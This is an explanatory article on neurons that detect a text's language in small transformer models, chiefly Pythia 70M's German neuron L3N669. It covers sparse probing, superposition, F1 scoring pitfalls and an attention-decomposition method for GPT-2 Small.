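# Neurons that detect the language of a text in small transformer language models

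## Background: what a neuron in a language model is and why one might track language

A language neuron is a single unit in a neural network that is active on most text in one language and mostly inactive on other text. The best evidence for such neurons comes from small transformer language models, which are smaller versions of the models behind modern chatbots. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found single neurons that track French text, code in the programming language Go, and documents from the US Patent Office. They called neurons of this broader kind context neurons, because each responds to a property of a whole passage. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) then followed one German neuron through the training of the model Pythia 70M. Its label, L3N669, means neuron 669 in layer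 3, counting from zero.

Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network runs by examining its parts. A neuron that detects German text is worth explaining because most neurons in language models have no single clear meaning, and one that does is a convenient place to start.

### Tokens, prediction and loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The splits can look arbitrary. For example, "Harvard" is one token when a space comes before it, but two tokens, "Har" and "vard", when none does. At every position, the model predicts the next token by assigning a probability to each token in the vocabulary.

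Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its computation, so that the predictions improve. The yardstick is cross-entropy loss. For a passage of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared at position t, on the basis of the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. A perfect predictor would score zero. If the average loss rises by 0.1, the probability of the correct token has fallen by roughly 10 percent (as a geometric mean over the passage). Researchers use this to measure what a neuron contributes: they disable it and record how far the loss goes up.

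### From the residual stream to a single neuron

The model first turns each token into a vector, which in Pythia 70M is a list of 512 numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running sum at each position in the text is called the residual stream.

Each layer has two components, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer). Only attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP processes each token's vector separately, so it can use the fact that "Kommission" appeared six words ago only if attention has already moved information about that word to the current position.

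The neurons sit in the MLP. Let x be the residual stream vector at one position, after a normalising step that rescales it. Each neuron has a list of input weights u, a bias b and a list of output weights v. Its activation is

a = GELU(u · x + b)

The product u · x multiplies each entry of x by the matching weight in u and sums the results, so it is large when x points in the same direction as u. The neuron then adds a × v to the residual stream. The vector v is the same for every input, so L3N669 affects the rest of the model only by adding more or less of v.

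*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU, as GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at or below z. An input of 3 gives almost exactly 3, and an input of 1 gives 0.84. An input of −1 gives −0.16, and an input of −3 gives almost exactly 0. GELU is a smoothed version of an older function, ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because of the smoothing, a "silent" neuron can have a slightly negative activation, though never below about −0.17. An active neuron is one whose activation is well above zero.

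Gurnee and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for these values just after the GELU, not for the 512 entries of the residual stream. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, and the weights to match, would leave the model's behaviour essentially unchanged, so there is no special reason to expect any single entry to be meaningful. Doing the same to the MLP activations would generally change the model's behaviour, because GELU acts on each entry separately. Interpretability researchers therefore say that the MLP activations have a privileged basis. This makes it more likely that a single neuron corresponds to a single meaning, but does not guarantee it.

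### The Pythia models and their training text

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models openly, built the Pythia suite for this sort of study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, for each model: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps until the model had read about 300 billion tokens. Anyone who finds an interesting neuron in the finished model can search the earlier checkpoints for the point where it appeared.

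Pythia 70M, the smallest model, has 6 layers with 2,048 MLP neurons each, or 12,288 in total. Most of its parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, leaving fewer than 19 million for everything else. The 6.9-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and 524,288 neurons. A neuron's number identifies it only within one set of trained weights, and Gurnee and colleagues used V0, an early release of the suite that EleutherAI has since updated.

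A layer-0 neuron in Pythia cannot detect context, because Pythia runs the attention and MLP of each layer in parallel on the same input. In layer 0 that input is only the vector of the current token. (Pythia brings in word order through the attention layers, so a layer-0 neuron does not have access to the token's position either.) A layer-0 neuron therefore has the same activation on "die" in a German speech as in an English poem. L3N669 is in layer 3, so its input includes the output of three earlier attention layers. The classic transformer does not have this restriction, because the MLP in each layer reads the residual stream after that layer's attention has added to it. In GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model with the classic design, *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding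 text.

Pythia was trained on the Pile, an 825 GiB collection that Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) assembled from 22 sources, including web pages, biomedical papers, court opinions and computer code. An automatic classifier labeled 97.4 percent of it as English, a figure the compilers treat as rough. The largest deliberately multilingual source is the proceedings of the European Parliament from 1996 to 2012, in 21 languages. The proceedings make up 0.73 percent of the mix, or about two billion of the 300 billion training tokens, and German is only part of that. The compilers did not filter other languages out of their web text, so it will have contained some German too. German was therefore a small minority of the training text, but not a tiny amount in absolute terms.

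Both 2023 papers take their German text from the parliamentary proceedings, a corpus first built for machine translation. It contains the same debates in many languages, so subject and tone vary little between the German and the English, which makes it easier to isolate language itself. The drawback is that the corpus contains only parliamentary prose.

### Neurons with one meaning and neurons with many

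In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as "is in French" or "is a verb". A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to exactly one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M is a good example of the second kind. It fires on "prime factors", "International Coven", and many other unrelated word sequences. When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens of the Pile for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on the fragment "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 cases would conclude that the neuron detects a German word and miss nearly everything else it responds to.

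Most neurons are polysemantic. In *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), human raters spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking for one rule that covered most of its strongest activations. They found one for about 35 percent of neurons in ordinary transformers. That figure may be too high. The researchers later lost confidence in the measure because a neuron can fit one rule at its strongest activations but not at weaker ones.

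The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in very small networks trained on artificial data. One such network had two dimensions in which to store five features of differing importance. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so storing all five causes interference, meaning that each feature slightly affects the readings of others.

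*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example of when it is worth storing two features in one number, h. Each feature is present independently with probability p. The first adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1, so a positive h means the first is present and a negative h means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h is 0, as it would be if neither were present. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always guessing that the second is absent gives an error of p. If p is 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, fifty times as much. At p = 0.4 the errors are 0.32 and 0.40, and above p = 0.5 sharing gives the larger error.

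Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along separate neurons, rotating both features together by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, although the features' directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. They therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, without reference to individual neurons' behaviour, and require that the features can still be read back.

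### Why a language might get a neuron of its own

At the start of a sentence, the token "Die" could be an English verb, the English word for a gaming cube, or the German definite article for feminine and plural nouns, and the token alone does not show which. If it is the German article in a parliamentary speech, the next word could well be "Kommission". Gao and colleagues ran a profanity filter designed for English over the Pile, and had to restrict it to English sentences because it flags the German article as an obscenity every time.

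A network could handle this with a separate neuron for each ambiguous word in each language. Elhage and colleagues found three such neurons for the word "die" in the early layers of larger models with an activation function modified to make neurons easier to interpret. One fired on the word in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none fired on it in English. But this approach uses up neurons quickly, since the number needed grows with the number of words times the number of languages. The network needs fewer neurons if it detects once that the passage is German and lets later layers combine that signal with the current token. On this view, "Die, in German" is the sum of two features, "this is German" and "this token is Die".

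Superposition lets features share neurons, but a language feature may still get a neuron of its own. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) argue that this is partly because the feature is important. The language of a passage affects almost every prediction in it, so if sharing a neuron garbles that signal, loss increases on many tokens. In toy models, the most important features get dedicated dimensions.

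Few tokens identify a text's language on their own, so a network has to combine small clues, such as an umlaut, a common word ending, or an article that might also be English. Although a text either is or isn't in German, the quantity inside the network is therefore likely to behave more like a probability, with many intermediate values. Interference makes these values hard to interpret, because a modest activation could mean weak evidence of German or leakage from another feature that is strongly active.

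It also matters whether two features that share a neuron can be present at the same time. If only one is present at a time, the network has to separate strong activations from weak ones, which a function like GELU does easily by cutting off everything below a threshold. If both can be present together, detecting one of them requires treating medium and high activations the same but low ones differently, and GELU is poorly suited to that. German is a difficult case because it is present throughout a passage, alongside every topic, phrase and punctuation mark in it.

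Two-word phrases are the opposite case. The text up to a given token can end in "social security" or "prime factors" but not both, so the model never needs to detect both at the same token. Each phrase is also unambiguously present or absent. Phrases have to share neurons because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, while Pythia 70M has 12,288 neurons. As expected, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed.

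The argument is a plausible heuristic, but parts of it could also support the opposite conclusion. Languages mostly don't occur together either, so a German feature could in principle share a neuron with a French feature or a Python one. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a hundred neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, with later layers using the context to tell which is present. But this works only if another part of the network already represents the context, which is the information a language neuron provides.

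German is rare in the Pile, which complicates the argument. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, gives the usual rule that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. But the relevant measure should be how often features occur together, rather than their overall frequency. Co-occurrence caused the damage in the two-feature example, and in a German passage the German feature occurs together with everything else the network is representing.

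Recent work makes dedicated neurons seem less unusual than they did in 2023. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely using plain MLP neurons as using sparse autoencoders. Researchers had adopted these auxiliary networks because single neurons seemed to mix too many features to be useful. It is still hard to prove that a given neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it represents only one feature. Even a neuron that represents an important feature could also represent a very rare one that never appears beside it, and a random sample of text would probably miss the rare one.

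## How the neurons were found: averaging activations over long passages

Even the smallest Pythia model has too many neurons to inspect by hand, so Gurnee and colleagues searched them by probing. Probing means training a simple classifier (the probe) to predict a label for a piece of text from the model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds on new text, the activations carry information about the label. An ordinary probe uses every neuron in a layer, so its success does not show which neurons carry the information. A sparse probe can use at most k neurons, so with k = 1 its score measures how well a single neuron separates German passages from the rest.

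Sparsity also addresses an old objection to probing, that a powerful classifier can infer a label by combining scattered clues that the model itself never combines. A probe on a single neuron has only two numbers to fit, so if it can recognise German, the model has already done nearly all of the computation needed to identify the language.

### The passages

The text came from the European Parliament portion of the Pile, which labels each document by language. Gurnee and colleagues took 28,084 passages in nine languages, with roughly 3,100 passages in each: Swedish, Portuguese, German, English, French, Spanish, Greek, Italian and Dutch. Each passage was 512 tokens long, but only 511 were counted (the remaining position probably held a special marker), giving 14,350,924 tokens in total.

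Many of the documents were much longer than 512 tokens, so the researchers cut one continuous stretch from a random place in each. They didn't always use the opening, because it can contain clues about which country the speaker comes from.

The researchers assembled similar sets for two other kinds of context, with 5,397 source files in nine programming languages and 8,413 passages from nine of the Pile's sources. The code took more cleaning, and they kept only files whose language a program had guessed with more than 90 percent confidence. They also ignored the first 50 tokens of each file, where licence notices in English tend to appear. Accuracy was still lowest for HTML and XML, probably because such files contain so much plain text.

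### One number per neuron per passage

The label "German" applies to a whole passage, but a neuron has a separate activation on each of the passage's 511 tokens. Using the activation on one randomly chosen token works if a German neuron fires on every German token, but nobody knows in advance whether it does. It might fire only after a dozen German tokens, or only at the ends of words. Gurnee and colleagues cite work on factual recall in which MLP neurons matter most on the last token of a multi-token name. A probe that sampled the other tokens would miss these neurons.

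Their solution was mean aggregation. For each neuron, they averaged the activation a over all T tokens of the passage that were not padding (filler that brings short texts up to a standard length):

m = (1/T) Σ aₜ

Each passage then gives one number per neuron. For one layer of Pythia 70M, the dataset becomes a table with 28,084 rows and 2,048 columns.

An alternative to averaging is to take the maximum activation over the passage. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, reused most of this procedure, including the language task, to test sparse autoencoders. They tried both the mean and the maximum on texts of up to 128 tokens and kept the mean because it gave slightly higher accuracy. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, had less success with the mean. Karne compared the sets of autoencoder features active on related and unrelated sentences,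 and only the features at the final token separated the two cleanly. These results may not conflict, because evidence of a sentence's language is spread throughout it, while its meaning is complete only at the end.

### Ranking the neurons and fitting the probe

Suppose the target language is German. Let P be the set of German passages and N the set of passages in the other eight languages. The score of a neuron is the difference between its average in the two sets:

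s = (1/|P|) Σ m(p) − (1/|N|) Σ m(q)

where p runs over the passages in P and q over those in N. A neuron with a high s is more active in German passages than elsewhere. For k = 1, the selection step takes the neuron with the highest s in a layer. The researchers repeated this for every layer, language and model.

The sign of the difference matters because ranking neurons by size alone would place a neuron that becomes less active in German as high as one that becomes more active. Some later methods select both kinds. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes a 2024 method that takes neurons from the top and bottom of its ranking, and objects that it leaves unclear how many to take from each end. The paper instead uses the correlation ratio, which measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the language label explains, whether the activation rises or falls. To find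 Japanese neurons, for example, it compares 1,000 Japanese sentences with 4,000 in other languages.

Gurnee and colleagues next fitted a logistic regression to the selected neuron's averages. It gives the probability that a passage is German as

1 / (1 + exp(−(wm + c)))

and fitting sets the weight w and the constant c. When w is positive, the probability exceeds one half if m is greater than −c/w, so the probe amounts to a threshold on the neuron's average activation. Only one passage in nine is German, and a probe that always answered "not German" would be right 89 percent of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced class weights, which in this case make an error on a German passage cost about eight times as much as an error on any other.

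They scored the probe on passages held back from the fitting. Precision is the share of passages labelled German that really are German. Recall is the share of German passages that the probe labels German. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 does not count the passages that the probe correctly rejects, so the many easy negatives do not inflate it. Gurnee and colleagues also computed the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts correct rejections, and got largely the same results.

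An invented example with passages of four tokens shows the arithmetic:

| Passage | Neuron A on each token | Neuron A average | Neuron B on each token | Neuron B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (German) | 2.0, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 | 1.9 | 0, 4.0, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 (German) | 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 | 1.1 | 0, 0, 0.4, 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 (Dutch) | 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8, 0, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.5 |

Neuron A averages 1.5 over the two German passages and 0.1 on the Dutch one, so s = 1.4. Neuron B averages 0.55 and 0.5, so s = 0.05. A ranks first, although B has the largest single activation in the table, 4.0.

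With a threshold of 0.6, neuron A labels passages 1 and 2 German and passage 3 not German, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1. If the fitted threshold were 1.5 instead, only passage 1 would be labeled German. Precision would still be 1, but recall would fall to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. Neuron B with a threshold of 0.3 labels passages 1 and 3 German. One of those two labels is right, and the probe finds one of the two German passages, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

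High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things, while high precision with low recall suggests something narrower. When Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia 6.9B for passive verbs, they found a neuron with high recall and low precision. It fired on all the passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles used to modify nouns. A neuron they found by probing for verbs in general had the opposite profile, firing on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

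### What the average hides

A neuron that fires only on French nouns would also pass the test for French, because the probe uses only each neuron's average activation over a passage. That average would be well above zero in every French passage and close to zero in the others.

The problem goes further than nouns, because averaging over 511 tokens turns a weak tendency into a clear separation. Suppose a neuron fires at a fixed strength on 10 percent of French tokens and 5 percent of tokens in other languages, independently from one token to the next. A French passage then contains about 51 firing tokens, give or take 7, and any other passage about 26, give or take 5. A threshold at 36 sorts about 98.5 percent of the passages on each side correctly. With eight other languages in the set, F1 comes to about 0.94, although the neuron is silent on nine French tokens out of ten. (Real activations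 come in clusters, so the spread would be wider and the score lower.)

Gurnee and colleagues therefore went back to the neurons that scored well and recorded their activations on every token. They plotted the distribution of activations inside and outside the target language, and compared each vocabulary token's average activation in one context with its average in another. A neuron that responds only to French nouns would be easy to spot because it would be silent on most of a French passage. The neurons they report as context neurons were active on most tokens in the target context and on few others. In Pythia 1B, for instance, one neuron fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the same keyword.

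Even when every token is recorded, F1 can mislead, because it depends on how the researcher chose the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, measured against a sample of tokens from outside titles. When they counted all of its activations, fewer than half were on titles and the rest were on section headings. This pattern is easy to understand, but it could not be seen from the F1 score. Most tokens in a paper are neither titles nor anything like them, so a random sample contained few of the headings that would have lowered the score.

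### How much the selection method matters

Ranking by mean difference is crude because it ignores how widely a neuron's activations vary within each class, and it scores each neuron separately. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with four more elaborate methods and with neurons chosen at random. The table gives F1 on held-out data, averaged over all models and features, using the best layer for each combination of model and feature.

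| Selection method | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Time per run (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic (variation between classes relative to variation within them) | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights in a probe on many neurons | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information between activation and label | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
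| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

For finding single neurons, the quickest methods work as well as any. Optimal sparse probing, which searches for the provably best set of k neurons, does no better when k is one. It does slightly better with eight neurons, which can complement one another, but the search is a hard combinatorial problem when k is large, and it often hit its one-minute limit.

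The figure of 0.832 is an average over more than 100 features, not just language. The others include parts of speech, LaTeX formatting and the occupations of famous people, and some features are not represented well by any single neuron. The random baseline's score is also inflated. It comes from the best layer, which for the larger models means the best of 24 or 32 tries. Gurnee and colleagues say that in all of their experiments they first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference, so the "random" neurons had probably already passed one selection. Some of the tasks also had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, where a probe that always answers "yes" scores 0.67.

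Differences of a few thousandths between methods are probably noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench version of the test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 0.722 with one unit (standard deviation 0.009) and 0.852 with five units (standard deviation 0.003). Chanin estimates that two one-unit scores from single runs must be about 0.035 apart to differ reliably. A variant with 113 datasets instead of five, and a more careful fitting procedure, cut the one-unit standard deviation to 0.001. The averages of Gurnee and colleagues cover a similar number of tasks, so they are probably stable, and the gap of 0.26 between selected and random neurons is far too large to be noise. A single neuron's score for a single language isn't averaged over many tasks, so it may be less stable.

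A one-neuron probe also identifies only the best neuron when several carry the same signal. To find the others, the researcher has to remove that neuron and run the search again. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* instead uses a method that relies almost entirely on a model's weights, and several recent studies select neurons by the entropy of their activation across languages.

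### The German–English variant

Quirke and colleagues kept the one-neuron logistic probe and the F1 score but dropped the averaging. For every neuron in Pythia 70M, they collected 10,000 activation values from German parliamentary text and 10,000 from English. They fitted the threshold on 16,000 of these values, chosen at random, and tested it on the other 4,000. Each probe had only two numbers to fit, so they could probe the whole model without a ranking step.

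L3N669 had the highest F1, at 0.97, and 229 neurons reached at least 0.85 at some point in training. If L3N669's errors were split evenly, about 60 of the 2,000 German test values fell below the threshold and about 60 of the 2,000 English values fell above it. This accuracy is hard to reach on single tokens, because commas, numerals and many names look the same in both languages, and a neuron can classify them correctly only by using the words that came before.

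The German–English test doesn't average activations, so it also checks whether a neuron fires on German tokens generally. A neuron that fires only on German nouns could pass with averaging but fails this test. If it fires on a fifth of German tokens and never on English ones, its precision is 1 but its recall is only 0.2, which gives an F1 of 0.33.

But the score of 0.97 is not comparable with scores from the nine-language test. Half of the values are German, so a probe that always predicted "German" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. In the nine-language test, the same probe would have an F1 of 0.20. An F1 of 0.85 is therefore much less impressive in the German–English test than in the nine-language test.

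### Mistakes that each design would miss

A probe can only rule out explanations that its negative examples contradict. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a neuron for politicians. If the negative examples are all names of people who are not politicians, the probe cannot distinguish "is a politician" from "is about politics". If they are random tokens, it cannot distinguish "is a politician" from "is a person", because few random tokens are names.

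Quirke and colleagues used only English text as negative examples, so a neuron that fires on every language except English would get a perfect score, as would one that fires on German, Dutch and Swedish. Even a neuron that fires only on English would pass, because the fitted weight w can be negative, which makes a low activation count as a sign of German. The nine-language test distinguishes all of these from a neuron that fires only on German. The table below gives the F1 that some idealised neurons would get when the target is German, assuming equal amounts of text in each language.

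| What the neuron fires on | Nine languages, averaged passages | German and English, single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every German token and nothing else | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every token that is not in English | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Every token in German, Dutch or Swedish | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One German token in five and nothing else | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Each design checks something the other does not, so a neuron that did well on single tokens in all nine languages would be a much stronger candidate for a German neuron than one that had passed either test alone. Gurnee and colleagues in effect ran this combined test on their best neurons, since they used the nine-language probe and then examined the activations on every token. The score of 0.97 for L3N669 comes from only two languages, so by itself it is evidence that the neuron separates German from English, but not that it separates German from other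 languages.

Both designs are also limited by their use of parliamentary text. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their probes could be detecting a style or a topic instead of a language. Because the setting is the same in all nine languages, a neuron for formal speech or fisheries policy would fire in all of them and would not be mistaken for a language neuron. But a neuron that responds only to formal German would look like a detector of German in general, because neither dataset contains any other kind of German. A text message or a recipe in German would be a useful test, and so would English text about Germany.

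Separating a language from its written form is harder. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, selected language-associated neurons in larger models, such as Llama-3.2-1B, then repeated the selection on the same sentences transliterated into the Latin alphabet. For Hindi, the two sets of neurons barely overlapped. Across the languages not normally written in Latin letters, the overlap was mostly below 0.3 (1 would mean identical sets). Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the selection much less. Most of these neurons therefore seem to respond to familiar spellings and words, not to grammar or the language as such.

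Romanised Hindi is unusual, though, and may be rare in a model's training data. Karne avoided this problem by using Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. In Gemma-3-27B, the sets of active autoencoder features overlapped by 0.73 on average when a Serbian sentence was switched from one script to the other, and by 0.50 when the script stayed Cyrillic but the language changed to Russian. This suggests that script matters less than language, but the measure covers every feature active at the end of a sentence, and most of those presumably have nothing to do with identifying the language. The result therefore does not contradict the finding that the language-identifying units in particular depend on script.

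Among the nine parliamentary languages, only Greek has its own alphabet, so a neuron that detected Greek letters would score perfectly as a Greek neuron. German shares its alphabet with English apart from ä, ö, ü and ß. A detector for those four letters would never fire on ordinary English words, but the nine-language test would partly reveal it, because Swedish also uses ä and ö. Neither test includes German with the umlauts spelled out as "ae", "oe" and "ue", or German with scrambled word order. These would help to show how much of the signal comes from spelling and how much from sentence structure.

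## What makes a language neuron fire, and whether it responds to language alone

A neuron could get a high probe score by responding to individual German words or by tracking the language of the whole passage. The best way to tell these apart is to compare the neuron's activation on the same token in different languages. A neuron that is more active on "Haus" than on "house" may only be responding to a German word. The neuron in Pythia 1B that fires on "return" only in Go code is better evidence of tracking the passage's language, because the token is identical in other programming languages and the difference has to come from the text before it.

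Gurnee and colleagues concluded from such cases that one function of context neurons is to resolve ambiguous tokens. They plotted 24 of these neurons, each active almost exclusively in its own context.

The formula for a neuron's activation shows where the token and its context come in. Leaving aside the normalising step, the residual stream at any position is the sum of the current token's own vector, e, and everything that earlier layers have added, h. The activation is therefore

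a = GELU(u · e + u · h + b)

The term u · e is the same wherever the token occurs, and earlier text can affect the neuron only through u · h. A language neuron can respond to both terms, which helps explain its exceptions.

### Names, comments and scrambled German

The French neuron also fires on French names and other tokens strongly associated with France in text that isn't French. For a name like "François", u · e may be large enough to activate the neuron without any contribution from the context. This could still be useful for prediction, since a French first name makes a French surname more likely.

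Many of the code neurons have the opposite exception and do not fire inside code comments, the notes that programmers write between lines of code. Most comments are in ordinary English, so a signal that helps to predict code would be of little use there. The exception suggests that these neurons do not simply average over the whole file, because a one-line comment would barely change that average. They probably depend heavily on the most recent tokens, or on the symbol that opens the comment.

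Indirect evidence suggests that grammar matters little to L3N669. Quirke and colleagues tested whether the model relied on the neuron to predict certain three-token German sequences even outside real sentences. They put each sequence after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German ones, then fixed L3N669 at its average activation on English text. This made the model worse at predicting the sequences they kept. Fixing the neuron would have changed nothing if it had already been at that level, so L3N669 must have been responding to the randomly chosen German words, though the three-token sequences were also German and may have contributed. This agrees with Verma and colleagues' finding that, in larger models, shuffling words changed which neurons they selected much less than changing the script did.

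### How evidence from earlier tokens reaches a neuron

If word order matters little, a language neuron could detect a language by adding up small pieces of evidence from many tokens. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Alex Gibson shows how the first layer of GPT-2 Small does something similar.

An attention head at position n gives every token up to that point a score, exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. This is the softmax function, and it produces weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs a weighted average of vectors, one per token. Gibson splits each exponentiated score into a factor that depends on where the token is and a factor that depends on which token it is:

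attention to token i = posᵢ × contentᵢ / Σⱼ (posⱼ × contentⱼ)

The position factors are scaled to add up to 1. The split is approximate because GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token vector and then rescales their sum. In the heads that Gibson studied, the approximation typically puts about 5 percent of the attention on the wrong tokens.

Attention is hard to analyse because the denominator includes every token, so the weight on "colour" depends on all the other words in the passage. If the denominator were constant, each token would contribute independently of the others.

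Gibson argues that the denominator is nearly constant when a head spreads its attention widely and has only weak preferences between tokens. If the tokens were independent random draws, the denominator's variance would be the content factor's variance multiplied by Σ posᵢ². That sum is 1/500 for a head that attends equally to 500 tokens, so the denominator's standard deviation is about 4.5 percent of the content factor's. The ratio is about 45 percent for a head that attends equally to five tokens.

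Words in real text are not independent, so Gibson also measured the denominators on 1,000 web texts, each time with "the" as the current token. For six heads whose attention fades slowly with distance, the values clustered around a common level. Three of the six varied more because they attend more to stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and texts differ in how many they contain. Computer code gave unusual values in two of the heads.

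Gibson therefore took the denominators from a single "calibration text" with an average density of stop words and treated them as fixed. The six heads have similar position factors, so one shared set can stand in for all of them. Their combined contribution to a neuron's input then reduces to

S = Σ posᵢ × c(xᵢ)

where c(xᵢ) is a fixed number for each pair of neuron and token. Here is an invented example for a neuron that distinguishes Commonwealth from American spelling:

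| Position weight | Commonwealth text | c | American text | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | colour | +6 | color | −6 |
| 0.15 | in | 0 | in | 0 |
| 0.15 | the | 0 | the | 0 |
| 0.20 | centre | +5 | center | −5 |
| 0.20 | of | 0 | of | 0 |
| 0.20 | the | 0 | the | 0 |

The Commonwealth text gives S = 0.10 × 6 + 0.20 × 5 = 1.6, and the American text gives −1.6. If the bias and all other inputs add −0.5, the neuron's activation on the final "the" is GELU(1.1) = 0.95 in the Commonwealth text and GELU(−2.1) = −0.04 in the American one. The neuron is active only in the Commonwealth text, even though the current token is the same in both.

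The position weights add up to 1, so S is a weighted average. It therefore depends on the proportion of revealing tokens among those the heads attend to, and does not keep growing as the passage gets longer. Word order matters only because nearer tokens carry more weight.

Gibson tested the estimate against the six heads' true contribution on 1,000 random web texts. Across the context-sensitive neurons, the median correlation was 0.95 and the median unexplained variance was about 14 percent. A correlation of 0.95 would leave only about 10 percent unexplained if the estimates also had the right scale and average, so part of the error is probably a consistent over- or underestimate. For example, the method consistently underestimates the heads' contribution to a religious-text neuron on the Bible, which has an unusual density of stop words.

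These figures show roughly what a neuron responds to, but they cover only the input from six heads. The neuron's activation also depends on the current token, the other heads and the bias.

### What the GPT-2 neurons respond to

Gibson's main example is neuron 704, which is active on Commonwealth English. The tokens that raise its input most include "colour", "favour", "centre" and "whilst", and those that lower it most include "color", "center" and "gotten". Gibson found the neuron using the model's weights and the calibration text, although it was not active on that text.

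But the tokens that raise the neuron's input also include "London", "BBC", "NHS" and "Melbourne", and those that lower it include "Texas", "GOP" and "baseball". An article about the NHS in American spelling would give it conflicting evidence. The paper's main text describes the neuron as a detector of Commonwealth English, while the appendix labels the same tokens "UK Culture and Governance", and both labels fit. A neuron can add up evidence from tokens without separating a variety of English from the subjects people write about in it.

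Similarly, a German neuron could respond to a text's subject as well as its language. Words like "Berlin" and "Bundestag" are good evidence that a text is in German, but they also appear in English reports about Germany. The parliamentary test sets would probably not reveal this, because they cover the same subjects in each language.

None of the neurons in Gibson's appendix responds to a whole foreign language. The closest is neuron 821, whose strongest tokens include the Spanish words "que" and "por", but also "Mexico", "Barcelona", "pitcher" and "inning". The strongest tokens for a few others include older English words such as "thou", "unto" and "hath".

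This absence is weak evidence that GPT-2 Small has no such neurons. Gibson used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to label the neurons, and told it to leave out any neuron with many tokens that didn't look like common words or didn't begin with a space. GPT-2's tokenizer splits most German words into tokens like these, so the filter could have removed a German neuron. GPT-2 is also a poor model to search for one, because OpenAI filtered non-English pages out of its training text.

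The method also does not carry over to L3N669, because Pythia uses rotary position encoding. Instead of adding a position vector to each token, this encoding rotates part of the vectors a head uses to compute its scores, by an angle that depends on position. A head's preference between two tokens can then change with their location. For example, it could favour one token at even positions and the other at odd ones, and Gibson could not rule this out in a preliminary look at Pythia models. Attention would then not split neatly into a position factor and a content factor.

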